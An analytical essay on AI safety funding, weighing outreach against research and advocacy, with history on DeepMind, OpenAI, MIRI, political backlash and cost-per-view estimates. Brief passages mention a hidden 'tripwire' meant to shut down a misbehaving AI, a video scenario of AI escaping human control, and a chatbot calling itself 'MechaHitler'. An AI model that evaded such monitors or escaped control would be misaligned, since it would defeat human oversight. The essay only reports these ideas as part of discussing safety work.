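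Some of these people contribute by accepting lower pay, which doesn't appear in any charity's accounts. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Someone who gives up a $2 million salary to work there forgoes about $1.8 million a year before tax, as much as all of MIRI's individual donors gave in its 2025 fundraiser. Outreach that persuades one such person to change jobs could be worth more than outreach that recruits hundreds of ordinary donors.

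### What the 2026 elections changed

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to Transformer's analysis, AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, even though most voters in NBC's exit poll named AI and data centers as at least a major factor. These findings are compatible, because a voter angry about the cost of living and a new data center may name both even if they would have voted the same way without the data center.

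The same analysis concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Groups favouring safety rules had spent $48 million and done well, while the industry's groups had spent considerably more and done poorly. Politicians now have less reason to fear being outspent for supporting regulation. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

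Public attention probably caused part of this change by giving candidates of both parties a reason to campaign on AI. A Democratic victory that had mostly other causes also contributed. Some of the change began before the election. In May the Trump administration was already considering British-style rules for vetting AI models, and Obernolte's bill passed its committee in June.

New laws could make companies pay for safety work without increasing public spending. If Congress requires companies to have their models tested, for instance, they will have to hire testers or pay outside ones. Such a law would still need President Trump's signature. More money for the American center would also take a second decision, because Congress has to provide funding separately after authorising it.

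## Can outreach attract the wrong people or provoke a backlash?

Outreach that raises no money wastes its budget, but outreach can also do harm, because some people respond to a warning about AI in ways that make safety work harder. They may start an AI company, dismiss the whole subject as one for cranks, or campaign against the groups that are worried. None of this harm appears in a charity's accounts, even if its essay inspires a reader to build dangerous AI.

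### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Persuading people that superhuman AI is dangerous also requires persuading them that it is possible. Some listeners will believe that it is possible but not that it is dangerous. Others will believe both and conclude that they, or at least someone responsible, should build it first.

The best-documented case involves Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, who went to the United States to look for investors. According to the Millicosm newsletter's review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the introduction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and count it among the effects of MIRI's work that they now regard with "ambivalence or regret".

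Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) retells a New York Times account that places the decisive conversation at a party at Thiel's home. Hassabis had planned to impress Thiel by talking about chess, and told him that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although both pieces have the same value. The accounts are compatible if Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel and Hassabis then made his pitch at the party.

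The Summit therefore helped a company that wanted to build very powerful AI get its first large investment. The founders seem to have already had the idea, since they came to America to raise money for it. The Summit's publicity didn't matter much to Thiel, who had helped found the event and had been giving to the Institute for years. DeepMind benefited from his existing relationship with the Institute.

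DeepMind might have found another investor, but perhaps not quickly. According to a second review of Mallaby's book, also titled *Book review*, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few people agreed with the idea. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more, because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone thought DeepMind too mainstream in 2012. But if other investors had become interested by then, the introduction probably brought the company forward by a couple of years at most.

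### How worry about AI fed into OpenAI

The connection between warnings and OpenAI is closer, because its founders were worried about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI the same year. Elon Musk was another co-founder, and the warnings that led him to give $10 million for safety research seem to have also contributed to the founding of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

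In remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Altman claimed that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman had some reason to exaggerate, since thanks from OpenAI are awkward for a critic of the company. TIME (2023) describes a selfie that Altman posted in February 2023 with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, which suggests he was willing to tease Yudkowsky. But Altman's own warning from 2015 makes it hard to dismiss the compliment as a joke.

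People who joined AI companies because they were worried about AI risk did some of the most important engineering. *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, attributes several of the steps that led to ChatGPT to people who hoped to make AI safer. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers first used it to teach simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to large language models, where it greatly improved their ability to follow instructions.

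Another step was WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Several safety-minded researchers worked on it because they thought a model would be more honest if it could look things up. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Dario Amodei, who in 2011 had told Tallinn that there might not be a bomb to defuse, led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of his arguments was that safety researchers needed stronger models to study.

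Paul Christiano, who helped develop the human feedback method, doesn't think it mattered much to ChatGPT's success. He argues that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained the model on examples of good conversations instead. In response, the retrospective cites an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The experiment is good evidence that the method made models more useful, but it can't show that nobody else would have developed the method a year or two later.

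One commenter on *What just happened?* suggests that drawing attention to the importance of AGI will inevitably lead some people to race towards it. If so, the commenter adds, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no way to get more safety research for each advance in capabilities. Another commenter defends Anthropic, arguing that it has done more good safety work than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place, and that it would probably support a pause.

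Even without Yudkowsky's writing, some company would probably have built something like ChatGPT within a few years, because computers were getting faster and Google was spending heavily on AI. But a few years matter a great deal. If the early outreach brought funding and powerful AI forward by the same several years, the field gained money but no extra time to spend it.

Readers' careers vary as much in their effects as readers' donations vary in size. An essay with 100,000 readers can be worthwhile if just one is a billionaire who donates to AI safety. But if that reader starts a successful AI company instead, the company could do more to speed up AI than all the other readers do to make it safer.

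### Did this cost AI safety any money?

Some money from people worried about AI went directly to the companies building it. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* lists a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI and a $500 million investment by FTX in Anthropic. These two sums together nearly equal what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. The list also includes investments in DeepMind by Tallinn and Musk, and in Anthropic by Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn has pointed out that he did not take part in DeepMind's first funding round, and that his investment fund joined later and ended up with about 1% of the company.

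If these donors had all funded research instead of investing, the field would have had much more money at the time. But a successful investment leaves the investor with more to give away. Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged shares worth far more than all the funding the field has ever received, although most of that may go to other causes. So recruiting people into AI companies has probably increased funding for AI safety and will probably increase it further. The recruiting may still have done more harm than good, because the same companies have increased the danger that the money is supposed to reduce.

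The people these companies attract can also change their minds. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models, resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI systems able to improve themselves could spiral out of control and destroy humanity. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic was known for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted at length in The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses*. That reputation had helped Anthropic hire someone who made its models more powerful, but he may also have been unusually likely to resign and explain his reasons to a newspaper.

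### Mistaken for Ray Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute both used the word "Singularity", but they expected quite different things. Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with machines and that the Singularity will come in 2045. The Institute had come to expect that a superhuman machine would be a catastrophe unless somebody solved some very hard problems first. An outsider could easily miss the difference, because Kurzweil had helped found the Institute's conference and was its most famous speaker.

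Around 2010 a LessWrong member complained that academics often confused the Institute with Kurzweil's projects, such as Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for two months and which they regarded as some sort of scam. The member said that academics who heard of Kurzweil, the university, the Summit and the Institute assumed the Institute was behind "all those crazy singularity things". Another member was often somewhat embarrassed to mention the Institute's full name, and a third had begun to call it an artificial intelligence think tank.

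These are impressions from a few people on one website, but MIRI heard something similar when it asked researchers about its name before changing it in 2013. Selling the Summit and the Singularity brand to Singularity University also made it easier to tell MIRI and the university apart. Some confusion remains, though. Globaia, a website critical of the movement, still groups Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the Institute and Singularity University under "Singularitarianism", along with the belief that humans and machines will merge.

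Journalists may also rely on familiar comparisons. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* records a dispute with Metz, a New York Times reporter who was writing a book about the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One participant complained that he kept comparing belief in the Singularity to religion, which did not explain why these particular ideas had influenced those people.

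The Institute probably gained more money than it lost by being taken for part of Kurzweil's circle. His audience bought tickets that helped the Summit cover its costs, and Luke Muehlhauser counted Thiel and Edwin Evans among the supporters who came to the Institute through an interest in the Singularity. Nobody seems to have recorded a donor refusing to give because he confused the Institute with Singularity University.

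The confusion more likely discouraged researchers from joining the Institute than donors from funding it. A donor can give quietly to an organisation that his friends think is silly, but a young academic who joins one has to list it on her CV and explain it in job interviews.

### The public relations critique of 2010

Some academics knew what the Institute was and disliked it anyway. A graduate student in pure mathematics argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that the Institute was driving away people who could have helped. The student thought that when a speaker says something that sounds absurd or boastful, listeners think less of both the speaker and the causes he supports, in this case reducing existential risk. They do so even if what he said is true, because they usually can't check it. Others then avoid the subject so that nobody will associate them with him.

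The student's main example was Yudkowsky's answer when asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. He said that Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, would take over responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety. Someone else would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up, but he knew of no one else who could take his place. A reader could easily take this to mean that his work mattered more than that of almost anyone else alive.

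Most of the clever people the student had met who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. The student believed that hearing of him had made these people less willing to think about existential risk. The student therefore thought that donating to the Institute did more harm than good, and urged readers not to give until the Institute required its staff to be more careful.

Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Institute, agreed that it had done some damage to the cause's reputation but thought its overall effect was positive. Vassar replied, as the student understood it, that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth having. That can't be right for donors, because $1,000 from someone who takes offence easily buys as much research as $1,000 from anyone else. It is doubtful for researchers too, because a brilliant mathematician may care a good deal about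 what colleagues think.

Another member of the site gave a better answer in a related discussion, arguing that people would have called the idea of dangerous superhuman AI crazy fifteen years earlier, before the Institute existed. If so, the student's friends might have laughed at the idea no matter who had first told them about it. The student had no comparison group of mathematicians who had heard the same argument from someone more modest.

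In 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute. The student wrote that the post's concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and that they no longer applied to MIRI. The note withdrew much of the practical advice but not the underlying argument.

### Was LessWrong a cult?

Several readers thought the student had understated the problem. One newcomer wrote that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had convinced him to take existential risk much more seriously, but that things on LessWrong kept raising "red flags". The worst was a recent quarrel over a post by a member called Roko. The post, a thought experiment later known as Roko's basilisk, described a future AI that might punish people who had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky reacted furiously and deleted it, and Roko left the site. The newcomer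 said that anyone who heard only about this episode would reasonably conclude that LessWrong was some sort of cult, and he wondered whether to keep commenting there.

Readers argued about whether the site was a cult. One compared it with two checklists by anti-cult writers and decided that it probably was. Another used the same checklists, found between two and six matches on the longer one, "none of them particularly strong", and decided that it probably wasn't. When somebody asked whether Yudkowsky was getting rich, a third reader looked up the Institute's tax filing, which showed that it had paid him $88,610 in 2008. The median income in his city was about $69,000. Yudkowsky had worried since 1996 that living off admirers' money could easily create a cult.

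People kept talking about the basilisk long after the quarrel ended. One commenter on *What just happened?* thinks hardly anyone would remember Roko's post if Yudkowsky had left it alone. Sixteen years later, the basilisk is still a standard joke about the movement. The drone specialist Faine Greenwood mentions it in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026). She compares AI safety researchers to imaginary drone safety experts who are so worried about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs that they ignore the risk of a drone hitting an airliner.

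Greenwood's serious complaint, behind the jokes, is that many safety researchers live in the same part of California as the people who build AI, go to the same parties and read the same websites, while the public worries about jobs, data centers and scams. Greenwood is also suspicious of AI companies because they describe their own products as potentially lethal and then ask for a say in the rules. People who share this suspicion may mistake a charity's sincere warning for an advertisement, because OpenAI and Anthropic say much the same thing.

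### Did a bad reputation reduce donations?

Lost credibility is the outreach risk with the best evidence of having cost the Singularity Institute money, though the sums may have been small. The student advised readers not to give. A LessWrong member who thought the Institute might be generating bad publicity said money would be better spent on a health charity in poor countries. Another reader wrote that the Roko affair had "significantly" lowered his estimate of the Institute's chances of success. Donations fell the following year, but the drop was small enough that the timing of one large gift could explain it.

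Karnofsky's refusal in 2012 mattered far more, but he mainly doubted the Institute's plan and achievements. He would probably also have refused a perfectly polite charity with the same plan. His refusal shows that credibility brings in money, but not that publicity had damaged the Institute's credibility.

Since then, Yudkowsky has said stranger things in more prominent places without obviously driving donors away. He started giving interviews in February 2023 because he no longer thought anyone could make superhuman AI safe in time, and he expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void". In a TIME article that March, he proposed international agreements that would let governments "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A reporter asked about the article at a White House press briefing. Less than three years after it appeared, MIRI received $10 million from Moskovitz. The airstrike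 proposal may have kept some donors away, but their donations would have had to be very large to outweigh those MIRI received.

The subject itself may put ordinary people off more than the speakers do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised study in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction was the least effective at making people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The article also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which more than 1,800 people signed. That comparison is unfair to PauseAI, since signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. The study is better evidence, but it measured willingness to act, not donations.

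A charity that wants to protect its credibility can choose its speakers. The scientists at the Puerto Rico conference reassured Open Philanthropy in a way that MIRI could not. Few people asked whether Stuart Russell was running a cult when he said much of what Yudkowsky had been saying for years.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By 2025 AI safety groups had become influential enough to have political enemies. David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, attacked what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase that suggests a few rich people have manufactured public fear of AI. Fortune reported the phrase that November, alongside Nirit Weiss-Blatt's criticism of the field's donors. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that in October Sacks also accused Anthropic of consistently positioning itself as "a foe of the Trump administration".

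Critics are right that a few donors fund most of the professional groups. Their view that those donors also bought the public's worry is weaker, since two thirds of Republicans think AI is advancing too quickly, and most people's reasons have little to do with extinction. *How Trump Can Save the Future*, a Compact article by a conservative opponent of the industry, mocks the industry's belief that a "vast force" has assembled to slow down AI. It says this force consists mainly of parents, child safety advocates and state lawmakers with few resources.

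A group with 50,000 small donors would be much harder to portray as the tool of one couple. This is a reason for mass fundraising however much money it raises, and the recent attacks have made it a stronger one.

Some of the opposition to AI rules may be less spontaneous than it looks. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found that more than a dozen conservative influencers had published suspiciously similar posts opposing the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. He took the similarities as a hint of a coordinated campaign, but they don't prove that anyone paid for one, because influencers also copy each other without being paid.

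Opponents can also cost a charity money more directly. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) to several AI safety nonprofits, including Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several organisations had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. Even a charity with nothing to hide has to pay a lawyer to reply. If the work took 100 hours at $500 an hour, it would cost $50,000, a quarter of what PauseAI spends in an average year.

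### Why the backlash also brought in money

The AI industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, targeted Alex Bores, a New York politician running for Congress. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quotes Bores as saying that the super PAC's backers seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". The super PAC's fundraising also prompted some people to give to the safety groups' election campaigns, so the backlash increased funding on both sides.

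The right was never uniform in its backlash. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes conservatives who became interested in the subject because of chatbots that harm children as well as longer-term dangers. In December 2025 Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, urged safety advocates and the technology industry's allies on the right to make a deal. He wrote in *The Devil You Know* that some safety advocates were hoping the other side would soon lose power, while some of their opponents saw no reason to compromise when they had all the leverage.

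Those opponents had overestimated their strength. In 2026 the Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, described the contest between "accelerationists" and "doomers" as the state of the debate before May, when the Trump administration began to consider rules for vetting AI models. In November the safety groups' candidates did well.

Political hostility has probably held back public money more than it has held back private donations. Republican opposition helps explain why the American government's AI center has such a small budget, and some of that opposition was a reaction to people like Yudkowsky. But many of those politicians would have objected to any agency that might slow down a valuable industry. No large donor is known to have left AI safety because of Sacks or the subpoenas, and Coefficient was more than doubling its spending while the attacks continued.

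### Violence

A frightened person may also conclude that ordinary politics is too slow. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces a violent attack in 2026 to the same body of "doomer" writing that inspired Altman to start OpenAI. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Other people in AI safety also condemned it, while some opponents of AI with no connection to the movement celebrated it.

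Altman asked people that year to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer replied that he and other heads of AI companies had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, and that some of this language appeared in the same post. It is hard to tell people that a technology may kill everyone without alarming a few of them to a dangerous degree. A careful group can say that violence is wrong and would not work, and give frightened people something else to do.

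Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of the movement's technical experts raising the alarm before anyone had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. This is an argument for organising more people, whereas Yudkowsky's advice in 2000 was to keep the general public out of it for as long as possible. One attack isn't enough evidence to decide between them, because a larger movement would give more people a peaceful outlet but would also reach more people who might turn violent.

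There is no sign yet that the violence has reduced funding. It plausibly could, since a donor considering a first gift to a protest group may not want to support one associated with an attack. The large research organisations are less exposed, because their funders know them well and they don't recruit from the public. Even if protest groups lost donors, the field's total funding would hardly change. PauseAI has run on about $200,000 a year, and half of that is less than 0.01% of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

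## Is a dollar better spent on outreach or on research?

Someone with $1,000 to give to AI safety could fund two or three days of a researcher's work, or show several thousand people an explanation of the danger. If those people then donate more than $1,000 in total, the outreach may fund more research than the direct gift would have. Outreach groups usually know how much they spend to reach each person, but they rarely know how many of those people donate or how much they give.

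### What a reader is worth

For one kind of donor, the money raised per person reached is the conversion rate multiplied by the average gift. The total is the sum over all kinds of donor. The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to keep the sums easy:

| Kind of donor | Share of readers who give | Gift | Money per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $0.05 |
| Very large | 1 in 10 million | $10 million | $1.00 |

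If reaching each reader costs 10 cents, the charity raises $10.50 for every dollar it spends on outreach. Without the very large donors, it raises 50 cents and would have done better to spend the dollar on research. The choice therefore depends on how often outreach brings in a very large donor.

No ordinary campaign can measure that. A charity that spent $100,000 would reach a million readers, with about a 90% chance that none of them would give $10 million. In that case, it would raise $50,000, half of what it spent. About nine in ten charities that tried this would conclude that outreach doesn't pay, although in the example it returns more than ten times its cost on average.

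The campaign would recover its cost if just one reader in 200 million gave $10 million. To be 95% confident that the true rate of such gifts was lower, a charity would have to reach about 600 million people without receiving one. That would cost $60 million and take more than twice as many readers as there are adults in the United States.

Another way to judge these rates is by the share of rich readers who would have to give. Suppose that 10,000 Americans, or one adult in 27,000, could afford to give $10 million. If the readers are a random sample of American adults, the rate in the example means that one in 370 of the rich readers gives. The charity needs only one in 7,400 to break even. Neither figure is absurd, so a hopeful fundraiser and a sceptical one can reach opposite conclusions about the same campaign.

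These calculations include only counterfactual donations, and they leave out the delay before the money arrives. That delay weakens the case for outreach if research now is worth more than research in five years, as people who expect superhuman AI soon tend to think.

### What clicks and views cost

Mikhail Samin runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, a small group that tests ways of explaining AI risk to the public. In a funding appeal on Manifund, he reported that Reddit advertisements brought people to explanations of the risk for about 10 cents a click. Between 3% and 5% of viewers clicked, which he put at ten times Reddit's benchmark for its best-performing advertisements. About three quarters of the votes on the advertisements were upvotes, whereas almost all ordinary Reddit advertisements get more downvotes than upvotes.

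Samin said he didn't know the long-term results, including how far people changed their minds. He had raised about $23,000, less than half of what he thought he needed to find out. Also, not everyone who clicks will read the explanation. If one visitor in five finishes it, each reader costs 50 cents, and one reader in 100 would have to give $50 to cover the cost.

Video can be much cheaper, but its cost per view is hard to predict. In 2025, 80,000 Hours released a long video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly escapes human control. The organization spent about $160,000 on the video, including staff time, and had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The video got 8.9 million, so each view cost about 1.8 cents. At 50,000 views, each would have cost about $3.20. The same team's next video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and got 2.7 million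 views.

Abramovitch and Chen (2025) made the most ambitious comparison of such projects in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*. They wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health, and started with video because views are easy to count. They also worked out what a charity would pay to buy the same attention. The table includes two of those prices, which exclude the cost of making the advertisement or video.

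| What the money buys | Cost each | Share who must give $50 to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A click on Samin's advertisements | 10 cents | 1 in 500 |
| A view of the *AI 2027* video | 1.8 cents | 1 in 2,800 |
| A view of the Grok video | 6.4 cents | 1 in 780 |
| A 15-second view of a promoted YouTube video | 3 cents | 1 in 1,700 |
| A viewer of a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 6.7 cents | 1 in 750 |

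Nobody has shown that any of these audiences gives at the rates in the last column, although the rates are small enough to sound achievable. Many of the viewers are young or live in poor countries, and most were looking for something to watch. At the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours had not decided what it wanted viewers to do and had no measure of whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. Its staff guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website.

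Abramovitch and Chen tried to allow for such differences. They multiplied each minute of viewing by weights for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the reader of their spreadsheet agrees with it. On this measure, good AI safety channels produced 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video produced about eight ordinary minutes per dollar, and paying people the world's average wage to watch would produce ten.

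Much of the channels' advantage comes from the weights. Nearly everyone asked to name an AI safety YouTuber named Robert Miles first. The researchers estimated that he had produced roughly 32 unweighted minutes per dollar over ten years, which is four times what promotion buys but far below the weighted figures. They then counted a minute with his audience as worth twelve with an average person. They had some reason to, since three people had told them that Miles's videos were why they worked in AI safety.

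The estimates are also fragile. One maker of short clips recalculated his result as 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. He said the original estimate got his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten and counted too many weeks of his work as a cost. Abramovitch and Chen argued that unpaid weeks are still a cost, since nobody works unpaid forever. That seems right, but an estimate that can change twentyfold when someone disputes its inputs is a poor guide to where the next dollar should go.

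Miles's channel had cost about $1 million, so if the three people who credited him were his only recruits, each cost about $330,000. He surely recruited others who were never asked. A charity might reasonably pay $330,000 for someone who spends a whole career on AI safety, so some outreach could be worth its cost even if no viewer donates.

### Tallinn chooses tools

Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn in their May 2011 call whether he would rather see the Singularity Institute raise awareness of the problem or develop tools to address it. Tallinn replied, "Clearly tools are more valuable than awareness," according to the transcript, which both men edited. His example was a "tripwire", an automatic mechanism that would stay hidden from a powerful AI and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

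Karnofsky thought this might be premature, like trying to design Facebook before there was an internet, and asked whether the Institute's staff were capable of building such things. Tallinn still wanted them to try, because he thought the chance of dying in an AI disaster was so high that starting too early seemed much better than doing nothing. He knew of only two to five research groups that took safety seriously, and wanted many more. He also thought money could widen the search for answers, although the Institute seemed to have enough for what it was already doing.

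Yet when Karnofsky asked what the Institute had achieved, Tallinn said that its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem. He valued the Singularity Summit for spreading the idea, and had found that AI developers weren't necessarily aware of it. His answers are consistent if he thought that raising awareness had been the right first step and that research should follow. His own case supports that order, because he had already heard the warning and now wanted something to fund.

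### A hundred papers to persuade a profession

The same year, a participant in a rationality workshop argued for persuading AI researchers, since they may build the dangerous AI. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011) assumes that a random member of the profession will have the crucial insight, and that humanity survives if that person takes safety seriously. Blog posts had already convinced the people who were easy to convince. The participant guessed that 100 good papers in the right journals would convince another 30%.

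Each paper would cost about $100,000, the cost of a graduate student for a year, so all 100 would cost $10 million. If the risk of disaster from AI is 10%, convincing 30% of researchers removes three percentage points of risk, or three in a billion for each dollar spent. The participant multiplied this by the seven billion people then alive and got "a little over two" lives saved per dollar, but the correct answer is 21.

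The participant found even two lives per dollar suspiciously good. Replies gave several reasons to distrust the model. Companies and armies in a race may choose speed over caution, so reckless teams are more likely than careful ones to finish first. A researcher who cares about safety may also fail to achieve it. One reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, said that concern is easy to show because "you just put on a look of grave concern". If outreach persuades the leading team to stop, the next team can still destroy the world, so persuasion only delays the danger, and in his view not by much.

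Another reader answered that convinced academics would not only hesitate but also start working on the problem themselves, and that universities have far more clever people than the Singularity Institute could ever hire. In that case a safety paper is both outreach and research, because it gives other scientists a reason to worry and a result to build on.

The figure of 21 lives per dollar doesn't show whether outreach is better than research. Any project that lowers the risk of extinction even slightly looks very good when the reduction is multiplied by seven billion people, so a fair comparison would need the same calculation for both options. The useful part of the model is its estimate of how many researchers 100 papers would convince, but later events give some reason to doubt it. The 2015 grants alone led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and AI companies and universities have published many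 more since. Yet only 21% of the AI experts in Field's survey knew much about instrumental convergence, one of the basic ideas in the case for worrying about AI.

### MIRI puts the public first

MIRI had chosen research when it sold the Summit, but in January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would now come before technical research. Its leaders had concluded that research was very unlikely to make superhuman AI safe in time, and that only an international halt to developing it was likely to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted the public and politicians to understand the danger well enough to support a halt.

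MIRI made this change to gain time, not to raise money. In 2011 the objection to persuasion had been that it only gains time, but by 2024 MIRI thought everybody needed time most. If its leaders are right that research can't succeed at the present pace, another dollar of research achieves little, while even a small chance of a treaty could be worth a lot. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks safety research is going well should prefer to fund research. Much of the disagreement about outreach and research is therefore about how hard the technical problem is and how soon superhuman AI will arrive.

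MIRI's history is also some evidence about Tallinn's answer, since he wanted its staff to build tools and they spent over a decade trying. They concluded that they hadn't got far enough. But MIRI worked on an unusually theoretical part of the problem, so its experience is weak evidence about other work, such as methods for monitoring the AI systems that companies use now.

### Is advocacy neglected?

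In a 2025 survey of the field, Michael Dickens argued for moving money from research to advocacy. Rethink Priorities commissioned the survey, but the opinions are his own. He argues that research reduces risk only if companies and governments act on it, and that too few people are trying to make them act. The survey includes a rough estimate that advocacy receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy estimated from LinkedIn profiles that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

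Dickens also thinks research would make more sense if there were more time. Ideally, scholars would spend 10 or 20 years working out good policies and then campaign for them, but by then it may be too late. He answers the objection that advocacy can backfire by saying that peaceful protests have tended to increase public support. He admits that people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

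The neglect of advocacy is a reason to consider it, but it doesn't show that the next advocate would achieve more than the next researcher. Three researchers for every advocate might be too many, or too few if nobody yet knows which laws would work. Dickens thinks that people already know enough to start, and that legislators can strengthen a weak law later. He also expected Congress to become friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections, and it seems to have done so.

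Evidence on which messages work is also scarce. Dickens supported Samin's advertising tests for this reason, saying that regulation was the most promising goal but that campaigners had little data on how to argue for it.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong safety laws, including a licensing system for the most powerful AI. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and persuaded three offices to strengthen their draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

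A former employee later wrote that the Center's own mistakes were part of the reason. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise, and two of its founding staff left early after disagreements about direction. The former employee gave these mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funders. This makes the account more credible, since an employee has a motive to blame the funders.

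The former employee still blamed funders for much of it. Major AI safety funders employed about four times as many people with academic research backgrounds as advocacy experts, and probably found research easier to judge. They also preferred projects with quick, visible results, but a lobbyist may spend years getting to know people before a useful bill comes up. The former employee was 90% confident that direct advocacy received 1% to 15% of AI safety funding. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5%, which would be about $20 million a year.

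The figure was already uncertain in 2025, and political spending has grown since. But the $48 million that safety groups and their supporters spent on the 2026 elections is less than 3% of what the main AI safety funders expect to give this year. Much of that $48 million came from other sources, so advocacy may receive a smaller share of those funders' money.

American tax law also favours research. Gifts to a lobbying group like the Center aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't make them. A donor who can deduct gifts at a tax rate of 35% pays $650 to give $1,000 to research, but $1,000 to give the same amount to lobbying. Small donors who don't claim the deduction lose no tax benefit by giving to a lobbying group, so such groups have a better reason than most to raise money from the public.

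### What the funders say

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute before he became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, explained in *lukeprog's quick takes* why he doesn't put public communication first. He wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. His examples include government safety institutes, export controls on chips, companies' safety policies and some technical research. He thought public argument might be necessary but was "far from sufficient", and acknowledged that writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people behind this progress years earlier.

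His list supports targeted outreach more than research. People had to persuade officials to restrict chip exports and companies to adopt safety policies, and they mostly did it in private. The Center for AI Policy was also trying to persuade officials in private meetings, so a preference for quiet work can't by itself explain why so few funders supported it. Muehlhauser has also warned against guessing why a project went unfunded, because Open Philanthropy turned down most of the proposals it saw, for many different reasons.

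Funders also worry about harm. A clumsy lobbyist could turn AI safety into a party issue or leave a congressional office unwilling to meet the next group, while a failed research project usually just wastes its grant. So it makes sense to hold lobbying groups to a higher standard. The former employee agreed, but thought funders had set the standard so high that hardly anyone could meet it.

Research money has been hard to spend for a different reason. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its research funding for a year or two. When his team looked for projects it was missing, it also found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start, so a research donor can't assume that a good researcher is ready to use the money.

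The shortage of grantmakers has become more serious as funding has grown. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work. If they handle all of the $1.8 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals so that its staff could look for people to fill gaps in the field.

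### When money is no longer the main shortage

Outreach was easier to justify as fundraising when the whole field had a few million dollars a year. The AI companies' founders and staff may give billions, so another $1 million from the public would change much less. Someone would also have to find a good use for that money, and the people who do this are already busy. Helping a capable person become a researcher or a grantmaker may now be worth more to the field than finding another donor.

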